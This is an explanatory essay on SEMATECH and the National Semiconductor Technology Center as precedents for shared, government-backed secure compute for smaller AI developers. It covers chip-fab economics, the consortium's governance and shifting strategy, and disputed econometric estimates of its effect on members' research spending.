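# SEMATECH and the National Semiconductor Technology Center as precedents for shared secure AI compute

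## Why would rival firms share an expensive facility?

In 1987, a group of competing American chip makers formed SEMATECH, a research consortium that they funded and governed jointly, with the federal government paying about half the bill. SEMATECH continued after its federal subsidy ended, but a later body with a similar aim, the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), did worse. US law requires the Commerce Department to establish the NSTC, but its nonprofit operator, Natcast, ceased operations in September 2025, a month after the department voided an award of up to $7.4 billion. Both bodies were meant to let companies share research and facilities too expensive for one firm. Some people now want the government to provide highly secured computing that smaller AI developers could share, and the record of the two chip bodies bears on whether that would work.

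Rival firms do not normally share facilities, and when they do, it is mostly because of what the facility costs and who else benefits from it. Chip making is an unusually clear example of both factors.

### What a fab costs, and who can bear it

A fab is a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that go through hundreds of steps of printing, coating, etching and cleaning. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab has 1,200 multimillion-dollar tools, costs about $10 billion and takes three to five years to build. Machines account for 70% to 80% of the cost, according to an analysis that Quartz (2026) reported. In the early 1970s, a whole plant cost about $4 million. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the law-and-economics think tank ICLE, puts the cost of a plant making today's most advanced chips at $10 billion to $20 billion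 or more. Even that may be low, since Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, put one planned Texas project at $55 billion or more.

Nearly all of this is fixed cost, which a firm must pay however much it sells. Suppose a fab costs $10 billion and lasts ten years. If its owner sells 400,000 wafers a year (the capacity of the model plant that the McKinsey Global Institute uses to compare costs between countries), the plant adds $2,500 to the cost of each wafer. For a newcomer with the same plant and a quarter of the sales, it adds $10,000. Even if its engineers are just as good, the newcomer will lose money at prices that give the larger firm a healthy profit.

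Economists call this a barrier to entry, a cost or condition that new firms must overcome and that protects established ones. Late entrants face a higher barrier. The McKinsey Global Institute points out that a firm building a plant for an older generation of chips competes with companies that have already written off much of their equipment and spent years reducing their share of faulty chips. Only three companies in the world manufacture leading-edge chips.

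The American Economic Liberties Project (2024), an anti-monopoly group, disputes that cost explains this concentration. It blames patent abuse, exclusive deals, weak antitrust enforcement, and takeovers that have cut the number of independent American chip firms by more than 40% since 2010. ICLE argues that the industry concentrated because duplicating such plants is wasteful. The takeovers are consistent with either explanation, since rising fixed costs would also push firms to merge. But the Project grants that chip making needs heavy capital investment. A small firm couldn't build a leading-edge fab even if its larger rivals competed fairly.

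Chip firms have found a way to share the cost of a plant without a consortium. Fabless firms design chips and pay a foundry to make them. The foundry fills its plant with orders from many customers and charges each by the wafer, so a chip designer's fixed cost becomes one that varies with its sales. ICLE credits this arrangement with increasing the number of specialised design companies from dozens to thousands. An expensive facility can therefore sometimes be shared without a government or a group of rivals, provided somebody is willing to own it and sell access at a price that small customers can pay.

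A foundry, though, sells manufacturing but keeps much of its knowledge of how to manufacture to itself. SEMATECH's members set out to pool that kind of knowledge.

### Two reasons to pool research

Research is a fixed cost as well. Learning to etch a finer line costs the same whether the firm makes a thousand wafers or a million. If ten firms each spend $10 million learning the same thing, the industry spends $100 million, whereas one joint project would cost each firm $1 million. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, a study of SEMATECH's effects, use the term "sharing" for the motive to avoid this duplicate spending.

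Some of the duplication is useful, though, because ten teams working separately may try several methods where one central programme might try one or two. In *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Webre (1987) listed this loss of variety among the risks of a single industry-wide consortium. He answered that the firms would probably not spend as much on their own anyway, because competitors would pick up the results.

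The other motive is spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to other firms without payment. In the 1980s, many chip makers took apart competitors' products to copy them. Webre cites a study which found that companies introducing a modestly improved chip lost the market lead in about two-thirds of cases, while those introducing a radically new chip kept it in three-quarters. A firm facing those odds will put its money into radical new designs and skimp on small improvements to manufacturing. American chip makers did roughly that, spending no more than 10% to 15% of their research money on manufacturing technology. The companies that built the manufacturing equipment were in a worse position, because most had sales under $20 million and couldn't wait ten years for a return that imitators might take.

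Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would be worth $20 million to each of ten firms, whoever carries it out. No firm will do it alone, because it would pay $100 million to gain $20 million. If all ten split the cost, each pays $10 million and gains $20 million. But any one firm does better still by staying out and getting its $20 million for nothing, as long as the other nine go ahead. If enough firms reason this way, nobody does the research. Irwin and Klenow call the motive for forming a consortium "commitment" because, on this account, the consortium binds its members to pay for research that also benefits firms that don't pay.

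Rival firms will only pool precompetitive research, research whose results they are willing to share because it comes before the products they compete on. Chipmakers might share a method for testing whether a new etching machine works reliably, but not the design of next year's processor.

The commitment explanation gives a stronger case for public money than the sharing explanation does. When firms pool research to avoid duplicating each other's work, they keep the savings, so they have every reason to do it without help. Irwin and Klenow therefore conclude that sharing gives no reason for government funding. When benefits leak to outsiders, firms spend too little because they gain less than the research is worth, and a subsidy can make up some of the difference. The benefit to outsiders may be large. In the studies of industrial research that Webre reviewed, society's return was, on average,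 about twice the return to the firm that did the work.

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, think Irwin and Klenow draw the line too sharply. Citing a point the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1962, they argue that even an inventor with a perfect patent, and so no spillovers, usually can't charge each customer exactly what the invention is worth to that customer. Buyers keep some of the value, so the inventor earns less than society gains, and a subsidy could again be justified. However, firms racing each other to a patent may spend more than the result is worth. Flamm and Wang also show how sharing could lead to research that nobody would otherwise have done. In their example, two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting work on their own products, and neither product is worth developing at full cost. If the companies split the cost of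 the preliminary projects, both products might be.

These objections are sound, and they mean that "it only saved the members money" isn't enough to condemn a subsidy. But the case for a subsidy is still stronger when there are spillovers, because they give a standing reason to expect too little research. The case for subsidising pure sharing depends on the details of the market, as Flamm and Wang themselves say. Large companies may well pool their research without public help and have no particular wish to let smaller competitors in. A government that subsidises sharing may then be paying for small firms to be admitted, which is a reasonable aim, but it has to check that they were.

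### Two ways to fail the smaller users

Incumbent capture occurs when established firms steer a shared or public body toward their own needs. It can happen without a conspiracy, because the companies that pay most of the dues and lend most of the engineers know most about what the facility could do, and they will tend to pick projects that suit the plants they already own. Before SEMATECH had federal money, Webre raised a version of this concern, that if its results spread too slowly, the members would keep benefits that taxpayers had helped to buy. He also considered whether members might use the consortium to set technical standards that hurt outsiders, though he thought its results would probably leak out too fast for it to become a barrier to competition.

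Funding fragility is the risk that a shared facility loses its money before it can do its work or support itself. High fixed costs make this worse, because the spending comes years before the benefit and a partly built fab is useless. Even very large companies plan around the timing of public money. *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) records that the chip maker TSMC postponed its second Arizona plant by at least a year, and that one reason it gave was uncertainty over its award under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds American chip making. Unlike TSMC, a start-up that had built its plans around access to a shared facility probably couldn't afford to wait.

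Protecting against one of these dangers can increase exposure to the other. An organization funded by dues from its biggest members is fairly safe from a change in federal policy, but it depends more on those members.

### The cost of guarding an AI model

The expensive thing to protect in AI is a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file has the model, because the weights encode its core capabilities, as the research institute RAND describes in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes its weights a target for everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also strip out the safeguards and pass the model on.

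The cost of protecting model weights from a capable state is largely fixed. The attacker needs only one copy, and will use the same skill against a small developer as against a large one if their models are equally good. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes defences such as purpose-built facilities, strictly partitioned systems, and "data diodes", which let information travel in only one direction. Designing these defences and proving that they work takes the same effort however few customers the developer has. Some costs do grow with the company, because a larger one has more sites to guard and more staff to vet.

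Both motives for pooling apply to secure AI compute. Ten developers who each build the same secure facility are duplicating work. And much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people who have no connection with the developer, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing theft. This is the main reason some people look to government. According to the summary of the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, stopping the most capable states would take perhaps five years of research plus massive investment, which companies have weak incentives to make. The think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national programme to do this. Governments also hold classified intelligence about attackers that developers can't see. Governments could instead order every developer to meet the standard, but another RAND report, on government's role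 in AI security, warns that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms.

Suppose adequate security costs $500 million a year (an illustrative figure, not an estimate). A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 1% of it on security. A developer with revenue of $1 billion would have to spend 50%, which would put it out of business. Now suppose ten developers share a single programme, two with revenue of $50 billion each and eight with $1 billion each, and make the generous assumption that the programme still costs $500 million in total.

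| Arrangement | Developer earning $50 billion | Developer earning $1 billion | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays alone | $500 million (1%) | $500 million (50%) | $5 billion |
| Equal shares | $50 million (0.1%) | $50 million (5%) | $500 million |
| Shares in proportion to revenue | $231 million (0.46%) | $4.6 million (0.46%) | $500 million |

Equal shares cut each developer's security bill by 90%, but the small developer's burden is still fifty times heavier than the large one's. Proportional shares remove that gap, though other fixed costs remain a barrier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI processors takes $3 billion to $5 billion of capital.

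Proportional shares also mean that the two large developers supply 93% of the money, and they would presumably expect a proportionate say. They might not join, however. Each would save about $270 million a year by joining, but would also relieve eight competitors of a cost that would have put them out of business. A large developer might give up that saving, which is 1% of its revenue, to be rid of those competitors. If one of the two leaves, the other's bill rises to $431 million, not far below the cost of going alone. If both leave, the eight small developers owe $62.5 million each, more than they would have paid under equal shares.

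## How did SEMATECH work, and what did its members share?

Japan overtook the United States as the world's leading chip producer in 1985, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In a talk included in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said that Japanese plants finished 98% of the wafers they started, while American plants finished 80% to 90%. With the same equipment, a Japanese plant produced two to three times as many wafers in the same time. By Moore's account, American firms were moving to new kinds of chip as fast as they could but weren't good at manufacturing them. Customers hadn't asked for better quality because they didn't know anyone could supply it until Japanese firms did.

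Part of the credit for Japan's rise went to the VLSI Project, a consortium of Japanese firms that their government helped fund in the late 1970s. American companies that tried something similar risked breaking antitrust law until 1984, when the National Cooperative Research Act gave registered research consortia a partial exemption. Moore recalled that chip firms had previously been afraid to discuss their work with each other except at certain conferences.

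In February 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, supplied an argument for public money. GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) reports the board's findings that Japanese companies led in 12 of 25 semiconductor products and processes, American companies led in 5, and the two countries were about level in the other 8. The board warned that Japan's lead would seriously impair American defences, which relied on technically superior weapons. The industry's trade association had set up a task force to plan SEMATECH five months before the board's report. But the Reagan administration at first opposed the consortium as industrial policy, and a former Commerce Department official told GAO that the government could justify joining only on grounds of national security. Congress authorised the money in December 1987.

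### Fourteen members and a silent partner

The founders incorporated SEMATECH as a nonprofit in August 1987. Its 14 founding members, including Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, had about 80% of American chip-making capacity. Only American-owned firms could join, and the consortium turned away a Japanese applicant in 1988. Irwin and Klenow identify the applicant as Hitachi's American subsidiary, but Flamm and Wang say it was NEC.

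SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year. Members paid half, and the Defense Department provided most of the rest as matching funds. The law capped total government contributions, including those from Texas, at half the cost. By July 1989, the members had contributed $143 million and the Defense Department $142 million.

Each member signed an agreement to pay its full dues for the first four years and to give two years' notice before leaving. These terms partly addressed the free-rider problem, because a member couldn't quit as soon as it suspected that the others would pay for the research anyway. But companies were free not to join.

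The members ran SEMATECH through a board on which each had one vote. American makers of equipment and materials shared a single seat through their own association, SEMI/SEMATECH. The Pentagon assigned oversight to DARPA, its research agency, whose programme manager attended board meetings but couldn't vote. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a think-tank study of SEMATECH's lessons for the NSTC, notes that the federal money came as grants. Grants let the members change course, whereas a research contract would have tied SEMATECH to fixed targets.

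DARPA had some leverage at the start. Before it paid anything, it made SEMATECH agree to set clearer milestones and to spend 20% of the budget on projects outside SEMATECH. Congress had also created a 12-seat advisory council, with one seat for a representative of small businesses. Nearly two years later, GAO found that the council had never met, because the Secretary of Defense hadn't sent the president the names of seven people to appoint.

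Because the Pentagon had so little say, it paid for a programme that only partly met its needs. It wanted affordable specialised chips in small numbers, and chips made of materials other than silicon, according to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in Issues in Science and Technology. The members chose to work on the mainstream silicon technology behind memory chips and other high-volume products, and the Pentagon funded the rest of what it wanted separately. Benzmiller (2011) goes further and concludes in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* that the government got no tangible return on its investment, partly because it had given up the power to set the programme's direction.

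GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) records that the National Security Agency, which has its own chip plant, received 35 technical reports from SEMATECH and was among the first to get a new type of machine that the consortium had helped develop. DARPA told GAO that its main reason for investing was to improve American chip manufacturing as a whole, and that technology for the Pentagon's own plants came second.

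### A fab that sold nothing

States competed to host the consortium, and Texas won in January 1988 with an offer that included a site in Austin, an office building and a warehouse. Builders converted the warehouse into a fab in 32 weeks, although a similar plant typically took two years. In March 1989 SEMATECH finished the first chips it made entirely there.

The by-laws prohibited SEMATECH from selling chips, so it could not compete with its members. Members remained free to do whatever research they liked on their own. SEMATECH used its fab to try out machines and methods. It measured its progress by the width of the finest lines it could print on a wafer, because narrower lines fit more circuitry on a chip. It planned to start at 0.8 microns (millionths of a metre), the standard of the day, match Japan at 0.5 and take the lead at 0.35.

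Member companies lent SEMATECH more than half of its technical staff, about 220 of 400 people by Irwin and Klenow's count, for 6 to 30 months each. The number each company sent depended mostly on its dues and ranged from 3 to 27 in September 1989.

Results reached the members mainly through these loans. An earlier consortium in Austin, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, had hired many of its researchers directly, and a review by the National Academies suggests that this made it harder for member companies to adopt its work. SEMATECH wanted people in the top 10% to 15% of their field. It promised not to hire any of them permanently without their employer's consent, because companies that feared losing their best engineers would have sent less capable ones. One member told GAO that it screened seven applicants for every one it put forward.

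The arrangement also had drawbacks. CSIS describes visiting engineers who had little experience running a budget and lobbied for their own companies' pet projects. SEMATECH eventually set up an investment council to judge proposals by common rules.

At first, members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's intellectual property for two years, after which other American firms could license it for a nominal royalty. The delay gave companies a reason to pay dues instead of waiting for the results, but it also slowed the spillovers that were the best justification for the public money. SEMATECH later dropped the rule, and in 1991 it also relaxed the members' early claim on new equipment.

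### What the members shared and what they kept

The design of its fab was one of the first things SEMATECH shared. In November 1988, more than 200 people from the member companies and the Defense Department attended a three-day workshop on building a similar one. Each company took home a full set of blueprints, specifications and manuals, and SEMATECH later answered 194 questions in writing. Six members planned to copy the design in new or upgraded plants.

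Members also shared the work of evaluating equipment. SEMATECH developed a standard test for new machines, in which engineers ran experiments to find a machine's best settings and then a marathon run to see what it could do. A companion model calculated the machine's cost of ownership, which covers the purchase price, the running costs and the wafers it spoils. Texas Instruments found that the spoiled wafers often cost far more than the other two. At least eight members adopted the model, and more than 100 suppliers asked for the software.

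Members also submitted about 50 measures of their performance, and SEMATECH circulated the figures without names so that each company could see how it compared with the others. According to CSIS, one company learned from these figures that it paid the highest electricity rate, and it got its supplier to lower it. By the early 1990s SEMATECH was holding more than 200 meetings a year on manufacturing. Members often found that they had been protecting similar trade secrets from each other.

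SEMATECH's members did not share product designs, production capacity, or process flows, which are the complete recipes for manufacturing particular chips. Withholding process flows caused trouble almost immediately. To get its fab running quickly, SEMATECH borrowed manufacturing technology from AT&T and IBM. AT&T supplied the process for one of its memory chips, along with engineers and partly finished wafers, but it considered the process proprietary, so SEMATECH couldn't share the details with the other members. Once the line was working, SEMATECH's chief operating officer saw no benefit to the members in improving it further.

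A company therefore needed its own fab to use most of what SEMATECH offered. The consortium's work in Austin made it cheaper to learn how to choose machines and run a fab, but a company still had to build the fab and buy the machines itself. A fabless firm couldn't have ordered wafers there. This limits SEMATECH's value as a precedent for giving small firms the use of an expensive facility.

### The turn to equipment makers

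SEMATECH had planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, with one production line based on IBM's technology and another on AT&T's. Moore said it made little progress this way, partly because the companies had joined for different reasons. Some expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without a plant running at full volume, which its research fab would never do.

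Early in 1989, a SEMATECH study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers and most of the rest from Japan. SEMATECH concluded that the American suppliers wouldn't survive the loss of business without major help. That spring it cut back its work on IBM's memory chip and reorganised its staff around projects to develop particular machines.

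SEMATECH's spending shifted toward projects with equipment makers. Irwin and Klenow report that these projects received less than $30 million in 1989 and about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. (GAO gives a somewhat lower share for 1991, with 48% of the budget going to outside research of all kinds.) SEMATECH's purchases of equipment for experiments on its own lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990.

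GAO attributes the change to the study of suppliers. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, say the main reason was that members were reluctant to share the manufacturing processes on which they competed. The National Academies add that the members' plants varied so widely in quality that some couldn't have used a sophisticated process from Austin anyway. These explanations are compatible, and AT&T's refusal to release its process is good evidence that members were reluctant to share. The study gave SEMATECH a new task when its original one was going badly. Equipment was also easier for rivals to work on together, because they all bought machines from outside suppliers and could gain from better ones without revealing how they made their chips.

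In these projects, SEMATECH typically agreed performance targets with a supplier and then helped pay for a machine that would meet them. Most suppliers were too small to afford a clean room, the dust-free space where chips have to be made. SEMATECH set aside a third of its own clean room for joint development and testing.

SEMATECH could also help a supplier prioritize chip makers' competing requests. One supplier, Silicon Valley Group, had tried to develop 28 subsystems at once because chip makers kept asking for different modifications. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests by priority, and the first ten became the standard system. GAO reports that this cut development time by nine months.

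Suppliers worried that competitors would learn their secrets in a shared facility. SEMATECH responded by moving most equipment projects to the suppliers' sites, and it generally let them own the resulting intellectual property.

SEMATECH changed its plan after it had already spent $177 million on the fab and its other buildings. At the end of 1991 it had surplus equipment that had cost $55 million, and in 1992 it was using only about 60% of the fab's capacity. GAO thought that if SEMATECH had carefully analyzed the suppliers at the outset, it might have built a cheaper fab for testing individual machines instead of running a whole production line.

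SEMATECH also could not make its members buy the machines they had helped pay for. Its largest outside projects were in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto wafers. Lithography took $108 million of the $287 million that SEMATECH spent or budgeted for outside research from 1988 to 1992, and most of the work involved two American suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. Members had first refusal on the new machines, but leading chip makers preferred to stay with Nikon and Canon, the Japanese suppliers that already gave them early access to important equipment. GCA closed. In 2001, the Dutch company ASML bought Silicon Valley Group's lithography business.

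### Planning the industry's next machines

Suppliers need to know what to build years before anyone will buy it. The chip industry addressed this with technology roadmaps, which are agreed schedules of the capabilities that future generations of chips will require. Chip firms had drawn up roadmaps before SEMATECH, and the consortium planned much of its early research in roadmapping workshops. CSIS credits SEMATECH with helping to spur the international roadmap that the industry later adopted. A supplier that trusts the roadmap can start work early because it expects many customers to want the same machine at about the same time.

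The industry's move to larger wafers in the 1990s illustrates why firms wanted to plan together. A larger wafer holds more chips, but it requires new equipment throughout the fab. Intel had led the move to wafers 150 millimetres across, and IBM had led the next move, to 200 millimetres. According to Ham and colleagues, representatives of both companies said the costs of leading had outweighed the benefits. The next step, to 300 millimetres, would probably cost more than $10 billion in new tools, compared with roughly $1 billion for the previous generation.

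This time SEMATECH set up a joint programme, and a group of Japanese chip makers formed another. The chip makers agreed on common standards before the suppliers had finished their machines. There had been ten systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers around a plant, but the two groups agreed to accept only two for 300-millimetre wafers.

They also agreed on a timetable, which turned out to be wrong. Chip makers found ways to fit more chips onto the wafers they already used, and in 1997 the industry went into a slump. That November they still expected large-scale production to begin in 2000, but by the following autumn the date had slipped to 2002. Suppliers that had kept to the schedule, spending $25 million or more on each machine, were now worse off than those that had ignored it. The members of SEMATECH's programme, who had set the timetable, lost much less because they paid for testing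 the machines while the suppliers paid to develop them. Ham and colleagues warn more generally that an industry with a single plan concentrates its risk.

### Foreign members and the end in Albany

The 300-millimetre programme, which began in late 1995, also brought in foreign companies. It had six American members, three European, three South Korean and one Taiwanese. With federal funding due to end in 1996, SEMATECH had to shrink and find new members to pay dues. In 1998 it formed a larger subsidiary, International SEMATECH, which also worked on lithography, manufacturing methods, and safety and environmental standards. The parent organisation restructured itself into the new body the next year. By then the annual budget, about $200 million until 1994, had fallen to about $160 million.

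Some people in Washington objected that foreign firms would benefit from research that American taxpayers had helped fund. SEMATECH required the new members to get written permission before using unpublished data from that research, and it didn't guarantee them licences to its patents. No Japanese chip maker joined International SEMATECH. Ham and colleagues think admitting one may have been politically impossible because the consortium had begun as a response to Japan.

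Moore counted the lack of new American members among SEMATECH's disappointments. The number of American chip companies had risen rapidly during its lifetime, but essentially none of the new companies joined, and foreign firms replaced the American members that left. In 2003, Flamm and Wang described a consortium with eight American and five foreign members.

SEMATECH ended up in Albany, New York, where a nanotechnology college eventually absorbed it. CSIS attributes SEMATECH's decline to the loss of federal money. By its account, SEMATECH first had to shrink, then admitted foreign members and paid less attention to American industry's needs, and never again had enough investment to stay vigorous. CSIS contrasts SEMATECH with IMEC, a Belgian research centre that still gets a quarter of its budget from public sources after 40 years.

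The history only partly supports CSIS's explanation, which it offered while arguing for permanent public funding of the NSTC. After the subsidy stopped, the remaining members paid more than before, and by 2003 the membership made up a substantially larger share of world chip sales than in 1987. IMEC's survival suggests that steady public money can keep such a centre going. But SEMATECH was still operating seven years after its public money ran out, so the loss was at most a slow cause of its end.

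## Did SEMATECH help the American chip industry?

After forming SEMATECH, American chip makers won back much of the market they had lost to Japan. In the talk published by the National Research Council, Moore credited many factors but was sure the consortium had played a part, and most of the industry agreed. The size of its contribution is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without it. By 2003, Flamm and Wang could find only three arguably rigorous studies of SEMATECH's effects, and they thought the one on research spending contained serious errors.

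SEMATECH probably saved its larger members money on research. The case that it caused the industry's recovery is much weaker, and none of the studies tested whether it helped or hurt new firms.

### Comparing members with non-members

Irwin and Klenow took their data from Compustat, a database of company accounts. They used American firms whose main business was semiconductors and which reported their research spending. Their sample had 71 companies and 689 firm-years (one company's figures for one year) between 1970 and 1993. It included only six of SEMATECH's 14 founding members: Intel, Texas Instruments, Advanced Micro Devices, National Semiconductor, Micron and LSI Logic. IBM, AT&T, Motorola, Hewlett-Packard and four others were missing, presumably because most of them had a main business other than chips.

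Before 1988, the six members spent an average of 10.5% of their sales on research, and non-members spent 7.4%. From 1988 the averages were 11.4% and 11.3%. So the members didn't cut their research in absolute terms. They raised it slightly while everyone else raised it a lot. Some of the non-members' increase may have come from new, research-heavy companies replacing older ones, which would make a simple comparison of averages misleading. Irwin and Klenow therefore estimated an equation of this form:

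research/sales = a × (member of SEMATECH) + b × (last year's research/sales) + firm, year and age effects + error

The firm effect captures each company's usual level of research, and the year effect captures anything that affected all the companies at once. The coefficient a is the difference that membership made after accounting for both effects. The estimates of a range from −1.0 to −1.8 percentage points of sales.

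The paper uses 1991 to estimate the effect in dollars. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion that year and spent $2.2 billion, or 10.6% of sales, on research. If membership lowered that ratio by 1.4 percentage points, they would have spent 12%, or about $2.5 billion, without it. The saving is about $300 million a year, or 9% of research spending by all companies in the sample. This estimate covers only six members, and nobody knows whether the other eight saved in the same way.

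Irwin and Klenow also wrote to all 14 current and former members. Of the five that replied, three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

Similar comparisons for investment and productivity were inconclusive. Investment fell as a share of sales at members and non-members alike, and the estimated effect of membership was too small to distinguish from zero. Annual growth in inflation-adjusted sales per employee rose from 9.6% to 13.1% at members and fell from 9.2% to 8.9% at non-members, but productivity at individual chip firms varies so much from year to year that the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are also too noisy to rule out a large effect of SEMATECH on productivity.

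More basically, as Irwin and Klenow acknowledge, the method can only detect a difference between members and non-members. If SEMATECH helped a supplier build a better machine and every chip maker bought one, the benefit would be included in the year effect rather than in the estimated effect of membership.

### What a dollar at SEMATECH was worth

A fall in research spending sounds like bad news for a research consortium. Irwin and Klenow read it as a sign of efficiency, and they used a small model to explain why:

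RE = RI + (1 + λ)θRS

RE is a member's "effective research", meaning all the research it benefits from, measured in dollars of its own research. RI is what the member spends on research independently. RS is the total that all members pay into SEMATECH. λ (lambda) is the rate at which the government matches those payments, and equals 1 if the government adds a dollar for every dollar from the members. θ (theta) is how useful SEMATECH's research is to that particular member. If θ is 1, a dollar spent by SEMATECH is worth as much to the member as a dollar spent in its own laboratory, and if θ is 0, it is worth nothing.

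Suppose each of the 14 members has sales of $1 billion and pays dues of 1%, or $10 million. Dues total $140 million, and the government's match raises that to $280 million. The research this money funds is worth $280 million times θ to each member, or 28θ% of its sales.

Irwin and Klenow assume that joining SEMATECH doesn't change the value of the next dollar a firm spends in its own laboratory. The firm therefore wants the same amount of effective research as before. SEMATECH now provides research worth 28θ% of the firm's sales, so the firm cuts its independent research by that much. Since it also pays dues of 1% of sales, its total research spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales.

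If SEMATECH instead existed to commit its members to research with large spillovers, their spending should have risen, by at most the amount of their dues (1% of sales, or about $100 million a year in all). The estimates showed a fall, so Irwin and Klenow concluded that sharing explained the evidence better than commitment did.

They did not publish a value for θ, but one can be calculated from their model and estimate. Setting 28θ − 1 equal to 1.4 gives θ = 2.4/28, or about 0.09. Each dollar SEMATECH spent was therefore worth as much to a member as about nine cents of the member's own research. All 14 members got this benefit, so together they could drop about $1.20 of their own research for every dollar SEMATECH spent.

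The same arithmetic suggests that the members didn't need the subsidy. Without matching funds, a member would gain if 14θ was greater than 1, or θ was above about 0.07. The implied value is only a little above that, but it is probably too low. Dues were 1% of chip sales with a ceiling of $15 million, so the six companies in the sample owed at most $90 million, or 0.43% of their total sales. Using 0.43% instead of 1% raises θ to about 0.15, in which case members would have gained comfortably from sharing without public money. This fits their decision to continue after 1996.

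All of this assumes that a firm can drop its own project once SEMATECH has done the work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*, a review of research partnerships between companies, universities and government, notes that firms usually need some research of their own to understand and apply what a consortium finds. Avoiding duplication therefore probably saves less than it would in theory.

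The profit figures also fit the model less well than Irwin and Klenow suggest. If members were simply doing the same research for less money, their profits should have risen by the savings, about 1.4% of sales. The estimated rise was 5 to 7 percentage points, about four times as much. Irwin and Klenow call this broadly consistent with sharing, but the gap suggests that something else was raising members' profits. Intel alone doesn't explain it, since the results held when they left Intel out. If members' sales were also booming for reasons unrelated to SEMATECH, their research would have shrunk as a share of sales even if they cancelled no projects. Irwin and Klenow got similar results when they measured research against assets instead, which partly answers this concern.

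### Errors in the original estimates

Flamm and Wang obtained the computer code and some of the original data but couldn't reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the labels on their estimates for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. By itself this hardly matters, because the two sets of numbers are similar. More seriously, one of the properly matched estimates, published as −1.04, came out as −0.01 when Flamm and Wang reran it.

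That estimate weights every firm equally. The companion estimate, which gives more weight to firms with more assets, stayed at −1.53, so the main finding holds only if large firms count for more. One reason to weight firms this way is that a tiny company's research ratio can change sharply from one year to the next, but Irwin and Klenow had presented the result as holding either way.

The comparison group was also odd. The six SEMATECH members in the sample were all large manufacturers with a broad range of chips, and only five of the other companies were of that kind. Another 27 made a narrower range of integrated circuits, 11 made only simple components such as single transistors, 10 were fabless, and 12 had no direct part in making semiconductors. The last two groups, 22 of the 71 firms, manufactured no chips, so they had little use for research on how to run a fab.

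Flamm and Wang repeated the analysis with more suitable groups. They then added 46 companies and five more years of data, up to 1998. The table gives the estimated effect of membership on research spending, in percentage points of sales.

| Companies and period | All firms count equally | Larger firms count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow's 71 firms, to 1993, as published | −1.04 | −1.53 |
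| The same firms, as re-estimated by Flamm and Wang | −0.01 | −1.53 |
| Broad-range chip makers only, to 1993 | −0.21 | −1.29 |
| All makers of integrated circuits, to 1993 | −0.68 | −1.52 |
| Makers of integrated circuits and fabless firms, to 1993 | +0.07 | −1.21 |
| Broad-range chip makers only, to 1998 | +1.24 | −2.28 |
| All makers of integrated circuits, to 1998 | −3.96 | −2.25 |
| Makers of integrated circuits and fabless firms, to 1998 | −6.53 | −3.70 |

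No estimate in the first column is statistically distinguishable from zero, while all but one in the second column are, and they all have the same sign. A firm's research ratio depends partly on the previous year's, so an initial cut carries forward and the longer-run effect would be larger. For the integrated-circuit makers up to 1993, an immediate fall of 1.5 points grows to about 2.3.

Even the estimates in the second column are biased, because each company's usual level of research and the effect of the previous year's spending were estimated from the same short run of data. Flamm and Wang tried a standard remedy, analyzing year-to-year changes instead of levels. The margins of error then became so wide that the fall in 1989 to 1992, when it should have been easiest to see, could have been due to chance.

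Flamm and Wang also let the effect of membership vary over time because SEMATECH had changed its plans so much. The year 1998 stood out because research spending jumped across the industry but rose less among the members. They speculate that the members' earlier work on speeding up new technology let them hold back on spending while others caught up, or that new foreign members had brought in extra resources. They found a small increase in research spending among equipment makers that belonged to SEMI/SEMATECH, but couldn't distinguish it from zero.

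Flamm and Wang conclude that SEMATECH somewhat reduced its members' research spending, to the extent that such estimates are reliable. In a talk to the National Research Council about the same work, Flamm said the effect was about zero.

Flamm and Wang were more confident that SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending couldn't settle the argument over subsidies. Irwin and Klenow had treated a fall in spending as evidence for sharing and against commitment. But in the models of research cooperation that Flamm and Wang review, firms that commit to joint research may spend less in total if the spillovers between them are small. And if SEMATECH's projects complemented the members' own work instead of replacing it, sharing could have made them spend more. A fall, a rise or no change could each be good for the country. This criticism seems right, and it would apply even if Irwin and Klenow's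 numbers were correct.

### What members and investors thought

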